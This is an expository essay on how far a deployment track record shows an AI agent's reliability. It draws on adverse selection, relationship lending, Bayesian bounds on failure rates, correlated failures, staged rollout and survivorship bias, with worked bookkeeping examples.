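# Whether a deployment track record reveals the reliability of an AI system

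## Hidden quality, repeated dealings and what a track record is

The track record of an AI system is the recorded outcomes of its past real use, together with the conditions under which they occurred. People who have used a system many times without trouble tend to trust it more, so they often check its work less. Whether they are right to do so depends on what they can infer from the record about the system's reliability. Statisticians, economists and software engineers studied versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, mostly in weapons software, used-car sales and lending.

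Suppose a firm has given 500 bookkeeping tasks to an AI agent, a language model that can act through tools such as a file system or a payments account. In most of the tasks the agent matches invoices to orders, and in a few it amends a supplier's contract. An employee has looked over every result, and nobody has found a failure. The employee's time costs money, so the firm must decide whether to stop checking. The firm is the user, meaning the person or organisation that decides whether to rely on the system again.

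### Reliability, the mix of uses and the version

Engineers define reliability for particular conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a definition from an international standard in its framework for managing AI risk. Under that definition, a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could vouch for their agents, uses almost the same definition. For the bookkeeping firm, it is enough to treat reliability as a single number, the probability that a system does a stated kind of task acceptably under stated conditions of use. The failure rate is the probability of failure per task (for vehicles, per mile), so an agent with a reliability of 0.99 at matching invoices has a failure rate of 1% on that task.

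The kind of task matters a good deal. Say the agent fails on one invoice in 1,000 but on one contract amendment in ten. Its overall failure rate then depends on the mix of uses, which is how often each kind of task or condition occurs:

overall failure rate = sum over kinds of task of (share of tasks of that kind × failure rate on that kind)

With 480 invoices and 20 amendments, the overall rate is 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 0.5%. If the firm is encouraged by this record and starts sending the agent as many amendments as invoices, the rate rises to about 5%, even though the agent has not changed.

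Software engineers distinguish faults, which are defects in a program, from failures, which users encounter (Williams 2014, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaching slides). Some faults stay latent and never affect the reliability the customer experiences, provided the customer keeps using the program in the same way. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) rates field use as the best testing information because it is real, often extensive, and nearly free. It also says the investigator should first characterise the whole population of uses, including rare cases. By that standard, the firm has plenty of evidence about invoices but only 20 observations on contracts.

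The same reasoning applies to choosing a system. In the economic model of *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the quality a user experiences depends on how reliable the system is at that user's own tasks, so a benchmark average can predict it poorly. Users who can easily correct an error may sensibly prefer a different system from users who cannot undo one, even when everyone agrees which system has the higher average.

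A failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, to include consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of harm. One of its measures is calculated by running each task several times, finding the success rate p for each task, and averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth scores 1. Both fail 10% of the time. But a user who has discovered the tenth task can avoid the second agent's failures by not giving it that task, which wouldn't work with the first agent. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability,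 so users still have reason to look at outcomes when benchmark scores rise.

A track record also belongs to a particular version of a system, meaning one fixed state of the model and the instructions, tools and safeguards around it. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment partly by its model, the software that runs the model, its tools, its credentials and its operating environment. They treat an agent with read-only access in a test environment as a different risk from the same product with live credentials. If the developer updated the bookkeeping agent's model after task 300, the firm has 300 clean results on one version and 200 on another. Together these support the current version less than 500 clean results on that version would.

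### Adverse selection

When the firm first bought the agent, it could not see how reliable the agent was. Economists call this a hidden type, meaning a fixed quality of a system or borrower that the other side cannot see before dealing with it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to show how much hidden types can damage a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

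*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Akerlof shared, includes a version with two qualities. In an illustrative market, half the cars are good and half are lemons, and buyers cannot tell which are which. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer. A buyer will therefore pay at most $6,500, the average value of a car to buyers. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they withdraw. Buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price drops to $3,000 or less. No good cars are sold, even though each is worth $2,000 more to a buyer than to its owner.

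Sellers of good cars leave the market when they value their cars at more than the average car on sale is worth to buyers. With these prices, that happens once lemons make up more than two-sevenths of the cars (about 29%). If only a fifth were lemons, buyers would pay up to $8,600 and the good cars would stay. A market can therefore survive some bad products, depending on their share and on the gap between what sellers of good products need and what buyers will risk. Adverse selection is the harm to a market when buyers cannot tell good products from bad and the bad ones are over-represented among those on offer.

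In Akerlof's own, harsher example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. Lowering the price to 0.75 drives out the best quarter of those cars, and the rest average 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. The same problem arises at any price p, because the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

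In Akerlof's account, the buyer of a new car knows only what share of new cars are good. After driving it for some time, the owner has a better estimate of its quality, but nobody else gains that information, and this is how the inequality of information arises. Akerlof found the same inequality in credit. Indian village moneylenders charged 15, 25 and even 50 per cent while large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10 per cent. Yet a middleman who borrowed in the city and lent in the village would tend to attract the lemons and lose money, because he did not know the borrowers. Iranian cotton-ginning companies that lent money for the next season expected heavy losses from unpaid debts in their first years because they lacked local knowledge (Akerlof had this from a mill manager). Lenders could acquire that knowledge, but they lost money on bad loans while doing so.

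*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI products. The market in their experiment is so large that a buyer learns almost nothing from one purchase about the next. A firm that keeps the same agent for 500 tasks is in a much better position, closer to the moneylender's.

Hidden types differ from hidden actions, which economists study as moral hazard. In moral hazard, one party cannot observe something relevant that the other does after they have made a contract, as when a landowner cannot see how hard a tenant works. A developer would be taking a hidden action if it quietly moved a customer's traffic to a cheaper model during busy hours. The distinction matters to the firm because it can expect a fixed type to produce similar outcomes on the next task of the same kind, but can expect this of a choice only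 while the reasons for that choice stay the same. If the developer has been careful because customers check, a decision to stop checking removes its reason for the care that produced the good record.

Adverse selection and moral hazard are hard to distinguish in data. Drivers with generous insurance might have more accidents because risky drivers buy more cover, or because cover makes people careless. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists this as one reason why tests of adverse selection theory gave ambiguous results. One study of a car insurer's data supported adverse selection, while another could not establish a link between accident risk and choice of cover.

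### The comparison with lending

Banks have long used relationship lending to deal with borrowers whose quality they cannot see. *Relationship Banking* (Boot, 2000) defines the practice by two features: the lender invests in information about a particular customer, often information that no one else has, and it judges whether this investment is profitable over many dealings with that customer. A transaction lender instead looks at one deal at arm's length. A relationship lender makes a loan, observes whether the borrower repays, and uses what it has learned to set the terms of the next loan.

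Botsch and Vanasco (2019), in *Learning by lending*, write down the pricing rule. Let π be the bank's current estimate of the probability of default, R the cost to the bank of each unit of money it lends (1.04 if it pays 4% interest), and c the share of the loan that it can recover from collateral. To break even, the bank must charge a margin above its own cost of at least

π / (1 − π) × (R − c)

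With R at 1.04 and c at one half, a bank that puts the risk of default at 5% needs a margin of about 2.8 percentage points. If a run of repayments brings its estimate down to 1%, it needs only about 0.55 points. The lower estimate is enough to reduce the margin, even if the borrower's business has not changed.

The firm with the bookkeeping agent faces a similar problem, and the terms line up as follows.

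| Lending | AI use |
|---|---|
| Bank | User |
| Borrower | AI system, in one version |
| Loan | Task |
| Default | Failure |
| Repayment history | Track record |
| Interest rate, collateral, size of the next loan | Amount of checking, permissions, difficulty of the next task |
| New chief executive | New version |

The last row is based on Botsch and Vanasco, who found signs that some of what lenders had learned about a company stopped being useful when its chief executive changed.

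The most serious limit of the comparison is that users may not see an AI system's failures. A bank notices a default because the money does not arrive, but a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Erlei and colleagues point out that users often cannot verify an AI system's quality either before or after use. So "no known failure" is a weaker claim than "no failure". Suppose the agent fails on 2% of tasks, independently. If the employee caught every failure, the chance of 500 clean results would be about one in 24,000, and the firm could all but rule out such an agent. If the employee noticed only one failure in five, the chance would be about 13%, and the firm could not tell from its files which case it was in.

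A developer can also replace a model between one task and the next, whereas a borrowing company seldom changes so quickly. Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent can drift outside its limits "without any explicit institutional decision". Many agents may also share one component, and a fault in it appears in all of them at once, so a user who divides work among ten copies does not spread the risk as a bank does by lending to ten borrowers. However, users of the same version could pool their records and learn much faster than any bank learns about a single client, provided that they use it in similar ways and tell each other about failures.

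Then there is the matter of who has something to gain. A borrower repays partly to get the next loan. An AI system may have no stake in whether anyone uses it again, while its developer certainly has one, and providers, as Erlei and colleagues note, generally have reason to publish favourable information and hold back the rest. In that situation the hidden type belongs to the system and the hidden actions belong to the company behind it. (A system that behaved well in order to stay in use would combine the two.)

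### Three questions about repeated use

A firm that says "we have used this agent for a year and it has gone well" could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

1. Does use inform the user about this system?
2. Does use make the system better?
3. Do the systems that users keep differ from the ones they dropped?

A user can learn how reliable an AI system is by using it, even if the system never changes, just as a bank revises its estimate of an unchanged borrower after each repayment. As the user's estimate changes, so does the amount of checking that makes sense. The user may also discover which tasks the system does badly and stop assigning them. The failure rate then falls because the mix of tasks has changed, even though the system's reliability at each kind of task has not.

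An AI system improves through changes to it or its surroundings. The developer may train a new model on logs of past mistakes, or the firm may rewrite the agent's instructions after a bad week. Either change creates a new version, so the more the system improves through use, the less of its record applies to the current version. Early failures may also make the current version look worse than it is.

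Selection can make long-serving agents look more reliable than new ones even if no agent improves and the firm learns nothing about any particular agent. If the firm tried five agents and dropped three after early errors, the two that remain will have longer and cleaner records than the original five had on average. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average caused only by a change in its membership. Botsch and Vanasco raise the equivalent problem for banks, where the length of a lending relationship is not random, so a simple comparison of old clients with new ones can mislead. A buyer who reads that long-serving agents fail less often than new ones might conclude that a new agent will improve with time, but the difference may be due only to the removal of the bad agents.

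## How a run of successes changes the estimated failure rate

A user can revise the estimated failure rate of an AI system after each task. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of each revision. The simple form of the calculation needs four assumptions.

- The tasks are independent. For a system with a given failure rate, the outcome of one task doesn't alter the chance of failure on the next.
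- The system is fixed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assume a "finalised" version of a vehicle for this reason and treat a major update as a separate problem.
- The mix of uses is constant. Developers usually build an AI system for a certain operating environment, and it is likely to make errors when that environment changes, according to Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*.
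- Someone sees every failure, so that a record with no known failures is a record with no failures.

### Two types of agent

Suppose the firm thinks its agent is equally likely to be either of two types. The better type fails on one task in 1,000 and the worse type on one in 20. The better type would complete 50 tasks without a failure with probability 0.999^50, or about 0.951. For the worse type the probability is 0.95^50, about 0.077. After 50 clean tasks, the probability that the firm has the better type is therefore

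0.951 / (0.951 + 0.077) = about 92.5%

If the worse type fails on one task in 500 instead of one in 20, the probability that the system is the better type is only about 52.5% after 100 clean tasks. The firm would need roughly 2,500 clean tasks to be as sure as it was after 50 in the first comparison.

Suppose an agent is one of two types, the better with failure rate a and the worse with failure rate b. Each task completed without failure multiplies the odds that the agent is the better type by (1 − a)/(1 − b). When both rates are small, n such tasks multiply the odds by about e^(n × (b − a)). The effect therefore depends on the absolute difference between the rates, which can be tiny even when one type is far more reliable. For example, an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks is a hundred times as reliable as one that fails once in 1,000. Yet if a firm initially thought the two equally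 likely, 100 tasks without failure would raise the probability of the better one to only about 52.5%. A firm that uses an agent will soon notice if it fails often, but will take much longer to find out about rare failures, including very expensive ones.

A failure, by contrast, multiplies the odds by a/b, so its weight depends on the ratio of the two rates. If the firm is 95% sure that it has the better type in the first comparison (one in 1,000 against one in 20), it should be only about 28% sure after a single failure. Its estimate of the agent's failure rate rises from 0.35% to about 3.7%, and it would need about 78 clean tasks to return to 95% confidence. If the worse type instead failed on one task in 500, the same failure would lower the firm's confidence only to about 90%. Whether a user who loses faith after one error is overreacting therefore depends on how bad the user had thought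 the agent might be.

The example also shows that experience can leave a user more uncertain. Statisticians measure uncertainty by variance, which for a choice between two types is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of the better type. By a standard identity,

variance before the task = expected variance after it + variance of the revised estimate

The last term can't be negative, so expected uncertainty can't rise with use, although a single result can raise the actual uncertainty. If P is 95%, the variance is 0.0475, and the firm can expect it to fall to about 0.0459 after the next task. But if that task fails, the variance rises to about 0.20.

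### When the failure rate could be anything

A real agent need not belong to either type, so the firm can instead ask which failure rates would make the agent's clean record unlikely. A system with failure rate p completes n independent tasks cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

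For the bookkeeping agent, 480 clean invoices give an upper bound of about 0.6% on its failure rate. The 20 clean contract amendments give a bound of about 14%, using the exact formula because n is small, so the firm can't rule out that the agent gets one in ten amendments wrong. With one failure among n tasks, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the firm needs over 50% more tasks to support the same claim.

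*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the 95% means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no failures. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound. To state such a probability, the firm needs a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates before it sees the record.

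One simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over this prior, the probability of n clean tasks is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + m clean tasks is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

probability that the next m tasks are clean, after n clean tasks = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean tasks, the next task has a 99.9% chance of being clean. But the chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is 1,001/2,001, or about one half. By this estimate, a firm that plans to give an agent as much work next year as it did last year has about an even chance of another clean year.

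The uniform prior is pessimistic, since it implies an average failure rate of 50% before any evidence. Zhao and his co-authors compare it with the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. The two priors give quite different estimates from the same clean record. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 95% bound after n clean tasks is about 1.9/n instead of 3/n, and the chance of another 1,000 clean tasks after the first 1,000 is about 71%.

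### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Critical systems in civil aircraft must often have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that nobody could show with existing methods that a piece of software met such a requirement.

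Their model uses hours of operation in place of tasks. After t0 hours without failure, the probability that the software survives another t hours is

((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

where a and b describe the observer's prior. An observer who brings no knowledge to the problem has, in their treatment, a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then reduces to t0/(t0 + t), which gives an even chance of surviving as long again as the software has already survived. To expect a billion hours in this sense, the observer must first watch a billion hours of clean operation, or about 114,000 years.

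A stronger prior shortens the wait, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. With a = 1, b acts as the number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the software before testing begins. Someone who will test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds that the software will then run a million more without failing, must start with b = 999,000 and so must already believe nearly everything the test was supposed to show.

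Littlewood and Strigini looked for other sources of confidence. One is a good development method. Suppose a method has produced ten successful products in ten attempts. Starting from ignorance, the chance that the eleventh also succeeds is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, which is hardly the confidence that a safety case requires. Another source is debugging, but its returns diminish. In their data from a command and control system, testers increased total running time almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later repairs remove faults that hardly ever mattered. (In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.)

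*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

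A popular way around the limits of testing is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the system take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But it is hard to show that the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would be expected under independence. A tester also couldn't safely infer independence from seeing no joint failures. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures, even though the true rate might be a thousand times what independence implied. A firm would run into a similar problem if it had a second agent check the first agent's invoices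 and multiplied their failure rates to estimate how often both would fail.

Butler and Finelli found one favourable case. If a system receives one input a day in service, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. Much office work done by AI agents is perhaps closer to this case than to flight control, because a developer can run many tasks in parallel. However, someone must also check whether each result is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the program.

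Software could still be extremely reliable, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody would know until after a very great deal of use. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable, and cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

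Most users of AI agents need much less. By the 3/n rule, it takes 30,000 tasks without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. That is a lot for one bookkeeping firm, but not for a few hundred firms that use the same version in the same way. The impossibility results apply to systems whose failures would be catastrophic, or that are used so much that even a very low failure rate produces many failures.

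### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something before the record begins, for example that the developer tested the system in simulation. Bayes' theorem can take this knowledge into account, but it requires a complete prior, which the assessor seldom has grounds for. Filling the gaps with a convenient mathematical curve adds unjustified assumptions. This may do no harm when the data contain plenty of failures, but Zhao and his co-authors warn that when there are few or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on those assumptions.

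Conservative Bayesian inference takes the least favourable prior consistent with what an assessor is willing to assert. Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011, according to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. In the version that Zhao's group developed for driverless cars, the assessor supplies:

- a target failure rate, ε, that the developers were trying to achieve
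- the assessor's confidence, θ, before road testing, that the system meets the target
- a floor below which the failure rate can't plausibly lie, since tyres and engines fail even if the software is perfect
- the record itself, as a number of miles and a number of failures
- the claim to be tested, that the failure rate is no higher than some bound p, where p is above ε

The output is the lowest probability of the claim being true, across every prior that fits these inputs. For a clean record of n miles or tasks it comes to

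θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The least favourable prior reduces this to the two-type calculation again. It puts all the assessor's confidence on a system whose failure rate just meets the target, and all the doubt on one whose failure rate is just above the claimed limit, because those two are the hardest to tell apart.

In the 2019 paper's numerical example, the claim is that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the target is a rate a hundred times lower. The ordinary 95% bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target needs only 69 million such miles to be 95% sure of the claim, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The same formula applies to office tasks. If the target is one failure in 10,000 tasks and the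 claim is one in 1,000, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 830 tasks without a failure, and one who starts out 10% confident needs about 5,700. The 3/n rule requires about 3,000.

The method can be more or less demanding than the ordinary bound, depending on θ, so the choice of θ needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues would base it on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as claimed, with some allowance for poor data. For driverless cars, they place much of their hope in relatively simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional means. A firm that buys a general-purpose agent may have nothing comparable, in which case the 10% figures are probably more realistic. If the assessor asserts nothing about failure rates below ε, no amount of failure-free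 operation will support a claim that the rate is below ε.

A conservative method can still overstate reliability if the record leaves out too much. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They found that when logs didn't record which kind of failure occurred, claims based on them could be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor tried to be cautious. The bookkeeping firm therefore has reason to record, for each error, whether the agent paid a false invoice or held up a good one.

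### Tasks that fail together

Invoices from one supplier tend to share a layout. If the supplier changes it, the agent may misread every invoice in the next batch. Failures can also cluster when one failure corrupts the system's internal state and makes further failures more likely. In either case the outcomes are not independent, so a run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of independent successes would be.

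A model that Salako and Zhao borrow from the statistician Jerome Klotz makes it possible to say how much weaker. It has two quantities: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tasks are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). When x is small, the probability of n clean tasks is approximately

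e^(−n × x × (1 − λ))

If tasks are independent, the probability that a system with failure rate x completes n tasks without a failure is about e^(−n × x). If failures cluster, it is about e^(−n × (1 − λ) × x), where λ measures how strongly they cluster, so a clean run of n tasks counts as about n × (1 − λ) independent tasks. For example, if failures come in bursts of five on average, λ is 0.8. A clean run of 500 tasks then counts as about 100, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.6%. When failures come in bursts, there are fewer bursts than there would be separate failures at the same failure rate, so a user is more likely to miss all of them.

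A clean record contains no bursts, so the assessor can't use it to estimate λ. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state some doubt about independence, then look for the least favourable prior as before. In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in this claim rises at first but eventually falls.

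If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a very long run of successes ends up favouring a pessimistic explanation, for instance that the tests were unrepresentatively easy or that the checking procedure missed the failures. The doubt allows for a system whose failure rate is higher than claimed and whose tests all succeed or fail together. Such a system is almost as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one, while a good system with a small but nonzero failure rate becomes less likely to have passed every test as the number of tests grows. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain of independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 4.7 in 100,000. For an assessor who gives just 0.35% probability to positive correlation between results, the 99% bound is one in ten.

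These are deliberately worst cases, and a firm need not take total correlation seriously if it has good evidence against it. A few failures scattered among many successes would provide some evidence, because they can't occur if all tasks succeed or fail together. A record with a few failures can therefore support more confidence than a perfect one. Confidence also never collapses if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, although that is hard to defend for software based on machine learning. Without either, the firm needs other evidence, such as a check that its tasks vary and that its employee would catch a wrong result.

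### Staged deployment

A user who can't establish in advance that a system has a low failure rate can still limit how much depends on the system. Bishop and co-authors formalised this approach for driverless cars as "confidence bootstrapping", which Salako and Muhammad summarise. The operator starts with a small deployment and uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum probability that the system will run without failure over a limited future period. If that period passes without failure, the evidence raises the minimum for later periods, and the operator can justify a larger deployment.

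Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an agent's failure rate on invoices is low enough to ignore for the whole rollout, and makes no assumptions about the remaining 10%. Before any use, the assessor can guarantee only a 90% chance that the first stage will be free of failures, because a bad agent could fail immediately. After n invoices without a failure, the assessor can rule out agents that would have failed early. The chance of another n clean invoices is then at least 97%, whatever the remaining 10% looks like. For a next stage ten times as long as the record so far, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 93%. A firm can therefore justify longer stages as its record grows.

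Staging lets the firm stop after an early failure, while the agent still handles few invoices and small payments. This benefit disappears if the firm wouldn't notice the failure or has already dismissed the people who used to do the work. The next stage must also consist of the same kind of work as the last. Staging doesn't make the agent more reliable. Under the uniform prior, an agent with 1,000 clean tasks has about a 10% chance of reaching 10,000 without a failure, whether the firm gets there in one step or in twenty.

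## How choosing which systems to reuse changes the record

A firm that deploys agents in stages will stop using some of them after early failures. Dropping these agents can cut the group's average failure rate by more than half, even if none of the remaining agents becomes more reliable.

### A thousand systems that never improve

Suppose users try 1,000 AI systems. Half of them fail on 1% of tasks and half on 10%. Nobody can tell the two types apart beforehand, and no system changes. Users drop each system at its first failure.

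A better system has a 0.99^20, or 81.8%, chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure. A worse one has a 0.9^20, or 12.2%, chance. After 20 tasks, about 409 of the better systems and 61 of the worse ones are still in use, and their average failure rate is

(409 × 1% + 61 × 10%) / 470 = about 2.2%

The average for the original 1,000 was 5.5%.

| Tasks completed | Better systems left | Worse systems left | Average failure rate | Spread (standard deviation, percentage points) |
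|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 475 | 295 | 4.4% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 452 | 174 | 3.5% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 409 | 61 | 2.2% | 3.0 |
| 50 | 303 | 3 | 1.1% | 0.8 |

Someone who saw only the average failure rates might conclude that the systems were improving with use. The effect can also hide a decline. If a bad update after task 20 raised every remaining system's failure rate by half, the average would be about 3.2%, still well below its starting value.

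Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 article, found the same pattern in failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets. The pooled data suggested that a system became less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. But each plane had a constant failure rate. The rates differed between planes, so the longest runs came mostly from planes with lower rates. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, describe this effect in groups of people, animals and machines, where those at highest risk tend to leave first. They warn that a policy based on the group's pattern can be a mistake if its success depends on how individuals respond.

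In the example, the spread of quality among the remaining systems also narrows, from 4.5 percentage points to 3.0. This does not by itself show that users know more about each system. A developer who knew which systems were bad could produce the same 2.2% average and 3.0-point spread by withdrawing 426 of the worse ones before anyone used them, and nobody would have learned anything from use. If users instead kept all 1,000 systems and recorded every failure, they would learn a great deal about each one, but the spread would stay at 4.5 points.

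Selection can also widen the spread. If only 100 of the 1,000 systems were of the better type, the spread would start at 2.7 points and rise to about 4.5 after 20 tasks, because removing bad systems would leave a more even mix of the two types.

### What the survivors' failure rate is good for

The 2.2% is a correct forecast for a randomly chosen remaining system. If each of the 470 remaining systems does one more task, about ten will fail. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for a single system. After 20 tasks without a failure, it has about an 87% probability of being the better type, so its expected failure rate is 2.2%. A user who has watched one system from the start can therefore update on its record as usual, even though other users have stopped using their systems.

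The right forecast for a new system drawn from the same population is still a 5.5% failure rate. A buyer who expects 2.2% because long-serving systems achieve that rate will see more than twice as many failures as expected.

Use also doesn't by itself lower the failure rate from 5.5% to 2.2%. Suppose a firm notices that agents that have done 20 tasks fail less often, so it gives every new agent 20 practice tasks before any real work. If it then deploys all of them regardless of their results, they will still fail on 5.5% of tasks. The practice helps only if the firm rejects the agents that failed a practice task, since those agents will fail on about 8.5% of real tasks and the others on 2.2%.

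### When selection biases an estimate

Statisticians have disagreed about whether a Bayesian needs to correct for selection. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) reports an argument by Dawid that no correction is necessary because a Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account, so it doesn't matter whether the analyst chose what to estimate before or after seeing the data. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), this was the predominant view among Bayesians until recently. Yekutieli shows that the argument works in some cases and fails in others.

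In his example, a student's test score is the student's true ability plus random noise. Ability averages zero and varies as much as the noise. A college admits only students with positive scores. If an admitted student scored 1, a professor's best prediction of that student's ability is 0.5, the same as without selection. A high school keeps every student, but the teacher may make predictions only from positive scores, as if weak students could retake the test until they got one. There, the best prediction from a score of 1 is only 0.10.

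An AI user can change a track record by removing systems or by removing results. If a firm drops an agent after a bad task, it can still learn from the records of the agents it keeps. But if it reruns failed tasks until they succeed and logs only the successes, it can't learn much from the log, because every agent would eventually produce a clean one.

*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) makes a related distinction about scientific results. Selective publication doesn't change what a reader should conclude from a given result if each study measures a separate quantity drawn independently from a known population, but it does if all the studies measure the same quantity. Copies of one version of an AI system are like the second case because they share a failure rate on any given kind of task.

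Suppose 200 firms have each given the same version of a system 100 tasks of the same kind, and the developer publishes a case study of a firm that saw no failures. If the version fails on 5% of tasks, a particular firm has only a 0.6% chance of seeing no failures, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 200 firms sees none. A reader who assumed that the developer had picked the firm at random would multiply the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 5% by about 62. A reader who knew that the developer had searched all 200 firms for a clean record would multiply those odds by only about 1.4.

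*Accounting for sample selection in Bayesian analyses* (2017) derives the general correction for selection, which divides the probability of the data under each hypothesis by the probability, under that hypothesis, that a case would enter the sample. If a developer publishes only clean records, any published record is certain to be clean whatever the failure rate, so a clean record is no evidence of reliability. Yekutieli cites a review of 25 reported links between genes and diseases. For 24 of them, the first positive report gave a larger effect than the later studies did.

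Dawid's argument also depends on a realistic prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities, selected the 932 with the most striking measurements, and calculated a range for each that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. When he used the prior that had generated the quantities, the ranges contained the true value in 95.3% of the selected cases. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, they contained it in only 65.4%. A user who tries many agents and keeps the one with the best results therefore needs a reasonable idea of how good agents usually are, or they will tend to mistake some of that agent's luck for skill.

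Users may also drop systems for reasons that the record doesn't show. In the example of 1,000 systems, suppose users notice odd behaviour that they don't log, and so drop half of the worse systems that would otherwise have survived. The remaining systems then fail on about 1.6% of tasks, although someone who saw only their logs would estimate 2.2%. Suppose instead that the better systems cost more, and users drop half of the better survivors to save money. The remaining systems have the same clean logs, but fail on about 3.1% of tasks. An assessor who doesn't know why users dropped systems can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

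Reports that cover only survivors can mislead much more. After 20 tasks, the 470 surviving systems have completed about 9,400 tasks without a failure. The 3/n rule would put the upper bound on their failure rate at about 0.03%, but they actually fail on 2.2% of tasks. The rule assumes that a failure would have appeared in the record, but here each failure removed that system's whole record from the report. Including the dropped systems gives 530 failures in about 13,500 tasks, or 3.9%. This is still lower than the 5.5% a new buyer should expect, because the better systems lasted longer and so did more of the tasks.

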